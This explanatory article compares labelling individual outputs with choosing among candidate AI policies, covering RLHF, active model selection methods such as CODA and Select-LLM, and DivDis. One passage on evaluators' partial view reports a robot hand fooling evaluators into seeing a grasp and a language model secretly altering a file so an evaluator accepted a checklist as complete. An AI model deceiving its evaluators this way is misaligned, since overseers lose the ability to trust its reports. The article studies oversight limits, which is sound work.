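# Choosing among a small set of candidate AI policies as a form of human oversight

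## Labelling outputs and choosing among policies

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means people checking how an AI system behaves and correcting it where it goes wrong. They mostly do this one output at a time. A person reads an answer and scores it or ranks it against another, and developers use the result to train or test the system. People can also oversee whole systems, in which case developers train several, somebody works out how they differ, and a person picks the one to keep. Both approaches need careful human judgement, which is scarce. Choosing among whole systems can get more oversight from the same amount of judgement, but it can also hide a fault that checking the outputs directly would have caught.

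### How labels train a policy

A policy is a trained system viewed as a rule that maps situations to actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, gives the example of a thermostat whose policy turns the heater on below 70°F and leaves it off otherwise. In general, the rule gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a chatbot, the situation is the prompt and the action is the whole reply. A classifier is the simplest kind of policy because all it can do is assign its input to a category. An output is one thing a system did, while the policy also covers what the system would do in situations nobody has tried.

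Output labelling is oversight in which a person scores, ranks or corrects individual outputs, and these labels are used to train or test the system. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied RLHF to language models at OpenAI, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) set out the pipeline in three steps.

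A labeller sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Developers ask labellers to choose between answers instead of scoring each out of ten because people are poor at scoring consistently, as Ziegler and colleagues noticed in their early experiments.

Next, developers fit a reward model to the picks. This is a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The usual fit assumes the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons:

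P(labeller prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being picked. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change them. Training adjusts the network to make the labellers' picks as probable as possible. The loss for each pick is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula assigns to it.

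Finally the policy trains against the reward model. It produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with:

maximise: average of r(prompt, answer) − β × KL(policy, starting model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Without the penalty, training can push the policy towards answers unlike any the labellers compared, where the reward model's scores are unreliable.

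When people label outputs, a small number of labels can already support a lot of training. For two tasks in which the model continued a text in a given style, Ziegler and colleagues collected 5,000 human comparisons and then trained the policy on two million answers scored by a reward model.

Lambert describes RLHF in 2026 as one of several training stages, alongside reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Some developers now train a set of specialist models and distil them into one. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. AI systems also supply many of the comparisons that people once made.

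### The limits of labels

Price is one reason for that last change. A human preference label costs a dollar or more in 2026, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while Lambert estimates that an AI label costs less than one cent. He counts about $500,000 as a smaller contract with a labelling firm. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compares the two sources at equal spending, estimating $1.30 per human sample. AI-generated data performs better at small budgets. Human data catches up on helpfulness as the budget grows, but a gap remains on summarisation.

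Those figures mostly concern chat answers. Labels cost more when the output is the record of an agent, an AI system that works through a long task with tools. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, had people decide whether an output met one stated requirement. Two groups each labelled the full set. The 2,458 labels took about 500 hours of skilled work, worth roughly $24,500, or about twelve minutes and ten dollars per label. The coding records averaged 49,000 tokens (word fragments) and ran to as many as 180 turns. Agents that operate a computer can take hundreds of steps, and *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) attributes many researchers' turn to AI judges to the high cost of human evaluation.

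Labellers also disagree. When Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four answers, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where random guessing would give 25%. They agreed with their hired labellers only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. Stiennon and colleagues got higher agreement by training labellers closely and answering their questions in a shared chat room. Their labellers matched the researchers' choice between two summaries 77% of the time. The researchers matched each other 73% of the time, so better training could have done little to raise agreement further.

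How much people agree depends heavily on the question. After Peng and colleagues removed requirements that were ambiguous or impossible to verify, their two groups agreed on 90.4% of the rest. Agreement looks much weaker on questions of value. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many labels record no settled opinion, since people will produce an answer on the spot when asked. Removing the most inconsistent labellers from their data changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

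Some of the disagreement is informative, however. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, points out that a labeller may stand in for the designers, give evidence about some fact, or exercise authority as a representative of the public. A labeller who stands in for the designers makes a mistake by departing from their view, but two representatives of the public can disagree while both doing their job. Averaging the representatives' answers discards the separate judgments the designers asked for.

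A harder limit is that people often cannot tell which answer is right. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked paid raters to fact-check single sentences from Google's Gemini model, with web search allowed. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and a majority vote 80.6%, compared with 87.7% for an AI fact-checker. But on the 280 sentences where the AI checker was least sure, people were right 71.3% of the time and the checker 60.5%. Sending people only those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

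*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test on 3,957 items, including unsafe plans by agents, deceptive behaviour and factual claims. Committees of three people were right on 62.5% of the items and the AI on 65.3%. The researchers chose items that were hard for models, so these figures don't show everyday accuracy.

One of their experiments shows that people choosing from a short list can fail to recognise the best option, which limits how much the list helps. Raters saw up to three candidate answers from an AI model in random order, each with a brief rationale. In some cases the model's top answer was wrong and another candidate was right. Among raters who picked a listed answer in those cases, only 11% chose the right one on a dataset about deception, and 16% on a dataset about values. A random pick from three would have been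 right a third of the time. The raters did not know which answer the model ranked first, so presumably they found the wrong answer and its rationale more convincing.

Some evaluators see only part of what the system did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites an early experiment in which people watched video of a simulated robot hand that had to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes hovered between the camera and the ball, and the evaluators mistook this for a grasp, so their approval rewarded the wrong behaviour. In a later experiment, a language model altered a file without a simulated evaluator's knowledge, and the evaluator then accepted that a checklist was complete.

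Lang and Forré give three reasons why a person cannot simply score everything a system does. The person may not see all of it. They may see it but lack the skill to judge it, as with a long mathematical proof. Or they may understand all of it but be unable to turn what they care about into a number. Comparisons ease only the last difficulty, because picking the better of two answers requires no number.

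### Choosing a whole policy

Policy-level choice is oversight in which a person picks one policy from a short list, called the candidate set. The three steps are making the candidates, showing how they differ, and choosing one.

Suppose a bus company has two driving policies, A and B, and both have passed its road test. An engineer runs them on recordings of 10,000 junctions, and they act differently at 40 of them. A stops for a pedestrian standing at the kerb, while B slows down and carries on. B also pulls out into gaps that A doesn't take. The company's safety officer watches a dozen clips, decides that a bus should wait for people at the kerb, and picks A. Scoring both policies at every junction would have taken 20,000 judgements.

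Each of those 40 junctions is a disagreement, meaning an input on which the candidates act differently. The dozen clips are a disagreement summary, meaning a selection or description of disagreements for the person choosing.

A little algebra explains the saving. Lang and Forré write the value of a policy as J, the average worth of what it does across all the situations it meets. Labels give information about that worth one case at a time. Policy-level choice needs only the sign of J(A) − J(B). If each case stands alone, like a single prompt or a single recorded junction, then any case where A and B act alike adds nothing to the difference, and

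J(A) − J(B) = d × (average gap in worth where they differ)

where d is the share of cases on which they differ, here 0.4%. A judgement spent anywhere else cannot change the choice. (On a real road the cases do not stand alone, since one different turn puts the two buses on different streets from then on.)

Leaving out the junctions where the policies agree can also hide mistakes. Suppose a branch covers a stop sign and both policies drive past it. Because they act alike, the junction is not among the 40 and no clip shows it. Comparing the candidates cannot reveal a shared error, which is a wrong output that every candidate gives. Someone labelling A's behaviour at that junction might have caught the error.

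Policy-level choice also gives the person very little control over how the AI behaves. Picking one of two policies settles one yes-or-no question, and picking one of four settles two, however long the person thinks about it. Thousands of labels can push a policy towards behaviour that no existing model shows, while the safety officer can only choose A or B. If both are too timid at roundabouts, the company's bus will be too. Whoever makes the candidates therefore has much of the influence.

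*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of oversight. Someone in the loop approves each decision, someone on the loop monitors and steps in on exceptions, and someone over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. Choosing among policies is closest to being over the loop, which scales well but reveals individual harms late. A good disagreement summary should help, because it shows the person particular cases before release. How much it helps depends on which cases it includes.

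### Answers, tallies and summaries

Three different activities can look like the same choice. On the screen, two of them are often identical.

The most familiar kind of choice is between two answers. This is ordinary output labelling, and it produces one data point. The pick gives no information about how either system behaves elsewhere, and little about whether the chosen answer is good. As Lambert notes, the "chosen" answer in preference data is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

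People can also choose between two policies by comparing their answers. To compare two finished models, Ziegler and colleagues drew answers from each, shuffled them, and asked labellers to pick the best. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers compare each model's summaries with ones that people had written. Labellers preferred the model's summaries 61% of the time for a small model trained on human feedback, and 43% of the time for a model ten times larger trained only by imitation. In both studies, each labeller judged one set of answers at a time. Their combined judgments ranked the policies, and whoever used the ranking made the choice between them.

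A ChatGPT user who sees two replies side by side and clicks on one could be labelling outputs or helping to choose among policies. Lambert explains that some companies use such clicks to train the next model, that others use them only to rank the models they have, and that the user has no way to know which. The public site Arena uses the same format to rank models from many companies.

Weaknesses in the labels also weaken the tally. Ziegler and colleagues found that their summarising models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, possibly because some labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The same pool of labellers then graded the finished models, which Ziegler and colleagues called "perilous". High marks showed that training had satisfied the labellers, but not whether the labellers had judged the right thing.

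The safety officer chose between policies from a summary. With this method, a person looks at a selection of disagreements between the policies, or reads a description of them, and judges a pattern of conduct, such as whether a policy waits for pedestrians, without scoring individual outputs. The main attraction is that people who struggle to mark a single manoeuvre may have a firm view on the pattern. The weak point is now the summary instead of the labeller. If the engineer's dozen clips happen to leave out the three junctions where A brakes hard enough to throw standing passengers, the officer can choose the wrong policy despite reasoning correctly from the clips.

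### Four questions for any such choice

The candidates may be existing models from different companies, successive versions from one developer, or policies deliberately trained to differ. Training policies to differ is possible because of underspecification, meaning that several policies can fit the same training data equally well but behave differently outside that data. Candidates that all come from the same data and method are more likely to share errors. A developer who keeps making candidates until one looks good has also made part of the choice before anyone else sees the list.

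The human choosing among policies might see raw answers, a score, a few video clips, a paragraph of description, or an argument from each side. A person or, often, another AI system selects this material, and the quality of that selection limits how good the human's choice can be.

An estimate of the resources needed to choose among policies should include the labels, the reader's time and expertise, and the computing used to make candidates and find where they differ. Watching twelve driving clips takes little time, but the total effort is greater if an engineer first had to train a second driving policy that the company never meant to use. The method should be compared with spending the same money on labels, since a reward model already extends those labels to many unlabelled outputs.

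No comparison can reveal errors that all the candidate policies share. Comparisons also miss disagreements in situations that nobody tested, and disagreements that the summary left out. Some behaviour looks fine in every clip because the camera was in the wrong place, as it was for the people who watched the robot hand.

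## Picking the best of several existing models with few labels

In 2025, Hugging Face, a website where developers share trained models, offered over 1.9 million of them. A team surveying wildlife can often use an existing image classifier instead of training its own. The team still has to find out which classifier works best on its own photographs, and a model's score on somebody else's data can be a poor guide.

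Active model selection reduces the number of labels needed to choose among existing models. An algorithm runs every candidate on the unlabelled inputs, identifies the inputs that would best distinguish them, and asks a person to label only those. The person still judges individual cases, as in output labelling, but the labels are used to choose a policy rather than train one. The person sees no summary of how the candidates differ, and the final choice is calculated from the labels.

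### Three labels for eight candidates

Suppose eight models answer the same yes-or-no question about a set of photographs, and one of them is always right, but nobody knows which. The algorithm finds a photograph on which four models answer yes and four answer no. A person labels it, and the algorithm eliminates the four models that got it wrong. Labeling a photograph that splits the remaining four evenly leaves two, and one more label identifies the model that is always right. Three labels are enough because log₂ 8 = 3. With 1,024 candidates it would take ten, since each label can at best halve the number of candidates.

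Labeling a photograph on which all eight models agree eliminates none of them. If no two models are wrong about the same photograph, each label eliminates at most one model, and the search can take seven labels.

Real candidates all make mistakes, so a single wrong answer no longer rules a model out. The person has to label enough inputs to see which model is right most often.

### Two models that both make mistakes

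Model A is right on 92% of inputs and model B on 88%. Both are right on 85%, only A is right on 7%, only B is right on 3%, and neither is right on 5%. The question is again yes-or-no, so when both are wrong they give the same answer. They therefore disagree only on the 10% of inputs where one is right and the other is wrong.

Score each labelled input +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. Over all inputs the average score is 0.07 − 0.03 = 0.04, which is the gap in accuracy. A random sample estimates that average with some error. The variance of a single score is 0.10 − 0.04² = 0.0984, so the average of n scores has a standard error of √(0.0984/n). If the gap is twice the standard error, the sample will favour A about 97% of the time. That requires

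n = 4 × 0.0984 / 0.04² = 246 labels

Now label only inputs on which the models disagree. A is right on 70% of these and B on 30%, so the average score is 0.4 and the variance is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. The same confidence requires

n = 4 × 0.84 / 0.4² = 21 labels

The saving is roughly tenfold because only about 25 of the 246 random labels are for inputs on which the models disagree. The other 221 or so score zero and don't help separate the models. In general, the saving is close to 1/d, where d is the share of inputs on which the models disagree, as long as the accuracy gap is small compared with d. Finding the disagreements takes computing time but no human judgement.

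The total still depends heavily on how close the two models are and on how reliable the labeller is:

| Case | Random labels | Labels on disagreements only |
|---|---|---|
| Only A right on 7%, only B on 3% | 246 | 21 |
| Only A right on 5.5%, only B on 4.5% | 3,996 | 396 |
| First case, but the labeller is right 71% of the time | 1,413 | 138 |

Cutting the gap from four points to one multiplies the labelling work by more than fifteen, but a wrong choice then loses only one point of accuracy, so a sensible user would settle for a near-best model. The labeller's mistakes are a more serious problem. The 71% is how often Jain and colleagues' raters were right on the sentences where their AI fact-checker had the lowest confidence, and inputs on which a group of models disagree may well be just as hard for people. The experiments in the rest of this section treat the labels in finished datasets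 as correct, so their label counts are too low for any task that people find difficult.

With this method, no one sees the 5% of inputs on which A and B both fail. About 12 of 246 random labels would have exposed such a shared error, but none of the 21 targeted labels do.

Those 21 labels also don't measure A's overall accuracy. If both models were right on only 5% of inputs and both wrong on 85%, with the disagreements unchanged, A's accuracy would be 12% and B's 8%. A would still be right on 70% of the disagreements, so the labels would be the same.

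### Deciding which input to label next

With dozens of candidates, each pair disagrees on different inputs, so an algorithm needs a rule for picking which input to label next. *All models are wrong, some are useful* (Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues, 2024) introduces Model Selector, which uses about the simplest rule that works. The method needs only the models' answers, not access to their internals.

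Every candidate starts with the same probability of being the best. After each label, the algorithm multiplies a model's probability by 1 − ε if the model was right and by ε if it was wrong, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Here ε is how often the best model errs. If ε is zero, a wrong answer eliminates a model, as with the eight candidates, but if ε is 0.3, it only lowers the model's probability relative to models that were right.

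To choose an input, the algorithm calculates how much each possible label would reduce the uncertainty about which model is best. It measures this uncertainty as entropy, which is 3 bits for eight equally likely candidates. In the ideal case, an input that splits the candidates four against four removes one bit. With ε at 0.3, the same input removes only about 0.12 bits, so the search needs many more labels. An input on which every model agrees removes nothing, because its label multiplies every model's probability by the same factor.

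Okanovic and colleagues got better results when they set ε higher than the best model's true error rate. If that model is 90% accurate, setting ε to 0.1 means that each right answer improves a candidate's odds ninefold against one that answered wrong, so a few lucky answers can decide the selection too early. They tune ε without any human labels by treating the candidates' most common answer as correct and simulating the whole selection with those answers as labels.

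In tests on 18 collections containing more than 1,500 models, the method needed up to 94% fewer labels than the strongest rival method to find the best model every time, and up to 72% fewer to get within one percentage point of the best. But on a dataset called Drift, it needed 24% more labels than the strongest rival to get within a point. Drift's inputs differ sharply from the models' training data, and ε was tuned to 0.5 for this dataset. At that value a right answer and a wrong answer count the same, so the method in effect samples at random.

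### How CODA works

Model Selector doesn't use a label on one input to infer anything about other inputs. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called CODA that does. If a person labels one photograph as a deer, CODA updates its estimate of how each model classifies deer in general.

CODA does this with a confusion matrix for each model, a table with a row for each true class and a column for each class the model might predict. The cell in row "deer" and column "elk" holds the estimated probability that the model predicts "elk" when shown a deer. CODA also tracks the uncertainty in each row by treating the entries like counts. Nine correct predictions out of ten and ninety out of a hundred both suggest 90% accuracy, but the second estimate is more certain. CODA represents the uncertain probabilities in each row with a Dirichlet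 distribution.

Before anyone labels any inputs, CODA adds up all the candidates' predictions for each input and takes the class with the highest total as a provisional answer. It fills in each model's matrix by comparing the model's predictions with these answers. It then blends in a fixed assumption that every model is right half the time on every class, so that the provisional answers don't fully determine the starting estimates.

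**Estimating which model is best.** The matrices give a range of plausible accuracies for each model, with each class weighted by how common it seems to be. The probability that model k is the best is

P(k is best) = ∫ f_k(x) × ∏ F_l(x) dx, with the product taken over every other model l

Here f_k(x) is how likely model k is to have accuracy x, and F_l(x) is the probability that model l has accuracy x or lower. The integral adds up, over every possible accuracy, the chance that k has that accuracy and no other model exceeds it.

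**Choosing an input.** For each unlabelled input, CODA considers every class in turn as the label a person might give. It recalculates each model's probability of being best given that label and measures the entropy of those probabilities. It then averages the entropies, weighting each class by its probability. The expected information gain is the current entropy minus this average. CODA requests a label for the input with the largest expected gain.

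**Updating.** After the person gives the true class, CODA finds the row for that class in each model's matrix and adds 0.01 to the column for the class the model predicted. It adds 0.01 instead of a full count of one because Kay and colleagues found that smaller steps kept the results more stable. The cycle then repeats. Whenever the labelling stops, CODA returns the model with the highest probability of being best.

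Kay and colleagues tested CODA on 26 tasks with about 3,600 models in total. The tasks included identifying animals in camera-trap photographs, finding tumours in tissue slides, classifying land use from satellite images and detecting toxic comments. They measured regret, the gap in accuracy between the model a method currently selects and the true best, and summed it over the first 100 labels. CODA had the lowest total on 18 of the 26 tasks. It needed fewer than 25 labels to find a model within one percentage point of the best on over half of the tasks, and fewer than 100 on over 80%.

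### Where CODA did badly

CODA's total regret was higher than that of random sampling on four of the 26 tasks. It did worst on CoLA, a test of whether English sentences are grammatical, where its total was 6.1 times as high, and on CivilComments, the toxic-comment task, where it was 2.3 times as high.

The CoLA run is alarming because it went well at first. After 50 labels, CODA favoured a model only 0.4 points below the best. Around the seventieth label, it switched to a model that gives the same answer to every sentence, and after 100 labels it still favoured that model, which was 56 points below the best.

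Kay and colleagues trace both failures to unequal class sizes combined with models that are much more accurate on some classes than others. CODA estimates how common each class is from the models' predictions, and the fixed half-right assumption pulls that estimate towards an even split. On CoLA, it therefore gave too much credit to a model that was perfect on the smaller class and useless on the larger one. The evidence suggests that the consensus prior, which rewards models for agreeing with the crowd, was not the cause. With no labels, the consensus alone picked a CoLA model about 5 points below the best. That choice was mediocre, but the gap was far smaller than the 56 points seen later. Removing the consensus prior also increased early regret across Kay and colleagues' benchmarks.

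The consensus is still a poor substitute for labels. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, choosing by consensus before any labelling gave a model almost 15 points below the best, and CODA closed that gap within 50 labels.

The most accurate model may also not be the right target on CivilComments. That model is right on 98% of the common class and 54% of the rare one, so someone who needs a filter for toxic comments might not want it even if CODA had found it immediately.

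### A test on programs written by AI agents

Lin, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSSL*, tried these methods on a very different set of candidates. They had AI agents write programs that train image classifiers from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. These programs and versions of human-designed methods made up 16,977 candidates across 35 selection tasks.

With 25 labels or fewer, random sampling did very well, and it had the lowest average regret on the pools of human-designed programs. This may be partly because these programs differ a lot. If two programs disagree on half of all inputs, labeling only the inputs where they disagree can save only about half the labels. But random sampling's results varied more between runs. The standard deviation of its final regret was 3.8 points, compared with 1.7 for Model Selector, while CODA gives the same result every time.

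CODA and Model Selector often found the best program sooner, but they did not always keep choosing it. In one task, grading eye disease from photographs of the retina, both had found the best program before the 25th label, but after 40 labels both switched to one with 30% worse accuracy. As on CoLA, more human labelling led to a worse choice. A user would have no warning, because calculating regret requires labelling everything.

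Lin and colleagues also tested whether labels are better used for training or for choosing. In one approach, they trained on all the labels and picked a program using automatic measures that need no labels. In the other, they trained on half the labels and used the rest to choose. On the retina images, where the automatic measures failed, the second approach raised accuracy by 19 to 26 points, depending on the selection method. On a set of driving scenes, it raised accuracy by up to 15 points. On the other four datasets, it lowered accuracy with every selection method, usually by a few points, though CODA lost 29 points on one of them. Reserving labels for the choice helps when the candidates vary widely and automatic measures can't rank them.

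### Measuring disagreement in free text

Two classifiers disagree when they name different classes, but two language models almost never write the same sentence, so a method for choosing between language models has to measure how different their answers are. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic et al., 2025) presents Select-LLM, which uses a similarity score that is near 1 for answers that match and near 0 for answers with nothing in common. For summaries, the score may be ROUGE, which counts overlapping wording, or BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words. For mathematics, the score is based on whether the two answers are equivalent.

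Select-LLM chooses the prompt with the smallest value of

Σ P_j × P_k × s(answer_j, answer_k), summed over all pairs of models j and k

where P_j is the current probability that model j is the best and s is the similarity score. This is the average similarity between the answers of two models drawn according to those probabilities. Say two candidates remain, each at 50%. If their answers to one prompt have a similarity of 0.9, the sum is 0.95. If their answers to another have a similarity of 0.2, it is 0.60, so Select-LLM sends the second prompt to a person. A model that has already fallen far behind barely affects the sum, however odd its answers are.

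The person supplies a reference answer. Select-LLM multiplies each model's probability by e^(s/τ), where s is now the similarity between the model's answer and the reference, and τ controls how much one answer can change the result. With τ at 0.5, the multiplier for a model that scores 0.8 is about 2.2 times the multiplier for one that scores 0.4.

Durmazkeser and colleagues tested Select-LLM on 23 datasets with 156 models, using existing answers and references. It found the best model with fewer annotations than the strongest competing method on every dataset. The reduction ranged from 14.9% on Russian-to-English translation to 81.8% on one-sentence news summaries. On six datasets, a simpler rule that picks the prompts with the least agreement overall performed better early on.

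The similarity score determines both which prompts a person sees and what counts as a good answer. Word overlap rates "the drug is safe in pregnancy" and "the drug is not safe in pregnancy" as nearly identical, so it could miss an important disagreement. The annotation savings also depend on the score. On the news summaries, the method needed about 85% fewer annotations than its strongest rival to get close to the best model under ROUGE, and 50% fewer under BERTScore. Durmazkeser and colleagues assume that every chosen prompt has a reliable reference answer, and they did not test the method with human preferences or AI judges.

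### Prompts that arrive one at a time

All these methods search a fixed pool of inputs for the most useful one. A company with a live service instead gets its prompts in a stream and has to decide on each as it comes. *Which LLM to pick?* (Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method for this setting called Online LLM Picker.

When a prompt arrives, every candidate answers it. The algorithm treats each answer as if it were correct and calculates how much the candidates' scores would then vary. It multiplies the largest of these variances by a measure of the remaining uncertainty about which model is best. The result, subject to a minimum that shrinks over time, is the probability of sending the prompt to a person. If the scores don't vary, as when every model gives the same answer, that probability is exactly zero.

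The rule randomly selects which prompts a person sees, but it favours some kinds of prompt. The algorithm corrects for this by counting an annotated prompt ten times if it had a one-in-ten chance of selection, for example. Without this correction, the favoured kinds would dominate the comparison.

Turrin and colleagues tested the method on ten datasets with over 130 models. It needed up to 71.67% fewer annotations than the best competing method to find the top model reliably, though on a grammar-correction task it saved almost nothing. Even with these savings, picking the best model in every simulated run required annotating 13% of the stream on the easiest dataset and 84% on the hardest.

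On medical text, several of the tools that Turrin and colleagues tried for comparing meanings gave nearly the same similarity score to every pair of sentences. This left the selection methods with no disagreement to use, so they in effect picked prompts at random.

### The best of the set

These methods return the best candidate in the set, or one close to it, but they don't guarantee that it is good. On MedCalc, a set of medical calculation problems, the nine models that Turrin and colleagues compared scored between 0.12 and 0.41 out of 1. Reliably finding the top one took annotations for 585 of the 750 prompts (78%).

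Durmazkeser and colleagues warn that selection based on limited evaluation may favour models that fail in unmeasured ways, especially in safety-critical settings. More labels of the same kind would not fix this, because the algorithm keeps choosing to label inputs where the candidates differ.

The labels used to choose a model also don't reliably measure its overall accuracy. Model A is right on about 70% of the disagreements and on 92% of all inputs, so its score on the labelled cases understates its accuracy. When candidates share many errors, the same score can overstate their accuracy instead.

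Measuring the chosen model's quality takes a separate random sample. Labeling 100 random inputs would give A's accuracy to within about five points, but this takes nearly five times as many labels as the 21 used to choose A. Even then, if A does something dangerous on one input in a thousand, there is a 90% chance that it would not do so on any of the 100.

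## Training candidates to disagree, then picking one

A team choosing among existing models is limited to the candidates it finds. If all of them rely on the same shortcut, no number of labels will produce a better choice. The team can instead deliberately train candidates that each fit the training data for a different reason.

### The cow in the desert

Suppose every cow in a training set stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. One classifier could learn to recognise the animal and another the background, and both would classify every training picture correctly and pass a test on held-out pictures from the same collection. But the animal classifier would classify a picture of a cow in the desert as "cow" and the background classifier would classify it as "camel", so the correct label for that one picture is enough to choose between them.

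The example comes from *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) and illustrates underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it could return many models with similar accuracy on held-out data from the training source. Ordinary testing gives no reason to prefer one of these models, so arbitrary details of the training run determine which one the developer gets.

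Changing only the random seed used in training can produce models that score almost the same on an ordinary test but differ more on unusual inputs. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in their seeds. On the ordinary test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Any two copies disagreed on about 16% of the ordinary test pictures and on 51% of pictures from ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied settings and positions.

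Much simpler models have the same problem. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate per day and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.45 and D = 4, so both pairs fit early case counts equally well. Yet in the standard epidemic model, about 30% of the population is infected at once at the peak with the first pair, and about 12% with the second.

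Training with many seeds is an easy way to make a candidate set, but the candidates may all learn much the same thing. Neural networks tend to learn the simplest feature, so fifty seeds could easily produce classifiers that all rely on the background. In a small test with three input features, Lee, Yao and Finn found that independently trained networks all used a roughly equal mix of the three.

### How DivDis makes its candidates

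The DivDis method trains one network with several output layers, called heads. The heads share the rest of the network, which turns a picture into numerical features. Each head turns those features into its own answer, so each is a candidate policy. Training needs labelled source data (cows on grass, camels on sand) and unlabelled target data from the setting where the classifier will be used. The target pictures must include some cows on sand or camels on grass, though nobody has to identify them.

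Training minimises the sum of three terms:

Σ cross-entropy(head i, source labels)
+ λ₁ × Σ mutual information(head i, head j) on the target data
+ λ₂ × Σ KL(head i's mix of answers on the target data, expected mix)

The first term trains every head to fit the labels. The second pushes the heads to differ by penalizing the mutual information between their answers. Mutual information measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's, and it is zero when the two are statistically independent.

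Simply rewarding disagreement would be a mistake. A head that gives the opposite of the background classifier's answer on every target picture disagrees with it completely, but it still uses only the background. If the target pictures divide evenly among the four combinations of animal and background, the possibilities are:

| Second head | Disagrees with the background classifier on | Mutual information |
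|---|---|---|
| Also uses the background | 0% of target pictures | 1 bit |
| Uses the background and answers the opposite | 100% | 1 bit |
| Uses the animal | 50% | 0 bits |

The third term, the regulariser, penalises a head whose overall mix of answers departs from the mix the developer expects, such as half cows and half camels. Without it, a head could also reach zero mutual information with the other heads by answering "cow" for every target picture. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the second and third terms.

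Each training step takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one, because the network processes a batch of source data and a batch of target data. In a two-dimensional test problem, both heads first learned nearly the same rule and only later learned different ones. The formula has no terms for animals or backgrounds, so experiments are needed to find out whether the heads learn rules that a person would recognise.

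### Choosing a head

Lee, Yao and Finn describe three ways to choose a head. The first is a simple form of active model selection. A person labels the target inputs on which the heads' predictions differ most (16 inputs in most of the experiments), and the head with the most correct answers is chosen. The second is to label a random sample of target inputs, which is less efficient but can be done before training. On a task that joined a picture of a handwritten digit to a picture of a car or truck, one targeted label was enough to find the better head, while random sampling worked with 32 labels.

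The third way requires no target labels. Grad-CAM, a visualisation technique, produces a heat map of the parts of a picture that most affected a model's answer. On the digit-and-vehicle pictures, one head's map highlighted the digit and the other's highlighted the vehicle. Both heads gave the same, correct answer, so labelling the picture would not have separated them. But a person who knows that the vehicle is what matters can pick the second head after seeing a single training picture. This is policy-level choice in the full sense, because the person judges the rule a policy follows instead of its answers. But the test was easy, because Lee, Yao and Finn read the maps themselves and the two features sat in separate halves of each picture. If one head used a bird's colour and the other used its shape, their maps might look alike.

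For random labels, they also derive how many a reliable choice takes. Let Δ be the gap in error rate between the best head and the second best. The best head is sure to come out ahead if every head's measured error rate is within Δ/2 of its true rate. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the truth. After m labels, the chance that a given head's measurement misses by more than Δ/2 is at most 2e^(−mΔ²/2), and the chance that any of N heads misses is at most N times that. Setting this equal to δ, the acceptable risk of a wrong choice, and solving for m gives

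m = 2 × (ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²

If two heads use independent features, and one is always right while the other is right half the time, the gap Δ is 0.5 and the formula gives about 35 labels at a 5% risk. That rises to about 53 labels for twenty heads with the same gap, and to about 3,500 for two heads with a gap of 0.05. Adding candidates therefore takes far fewer extra labels than separating two close ones. Training the heads to disagree helps because it tends to widen the gap.

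### How much the candidate set mattered

The main tests used Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds pasted onto pictures of water or land. Lee, Yao and Finn removed every mismatched picture, such as a water bird on land, from the training data, so that the background predicted the label perfectly. They then measured worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background it classifies worst. DivDis scored 82.4%, while random guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training scored 7.0%, because a model that classifies by background gets nearly every mismatched picture wrong.

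To test whether the gain came from the candidates or from the selection step, the researchers applied the same step to an ordinary ensemble of two independently trained models. The ensemble scored 34.8% when the models' predictions were combined and 36.0% when labels were used to pick the better model. Selection therefore added about one point, while using DivDis's candidates instead added 46. If both models in an ensemble rely mainly on the background, picking the better one still gives a model that relies on the background. Part of DivDis's gain came from extra data, because it used unlabelled target pictures to make its candidates and the ordinary ensemble did not.

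The same caution applies to a comparison of label counts. With 4 target labels, DivDis beat two methods that used 128 labels for training, on both Waterbirds and a similar task with photographs of celebrities. One of those methods added the labelled pictures to the training set, and the other used them to retrain only the network's last layer. Unlike DivDis, neither used the unlabelled target pictures. DivDis is still a good choice for a team that has plenty of such pictures and little time to label them.

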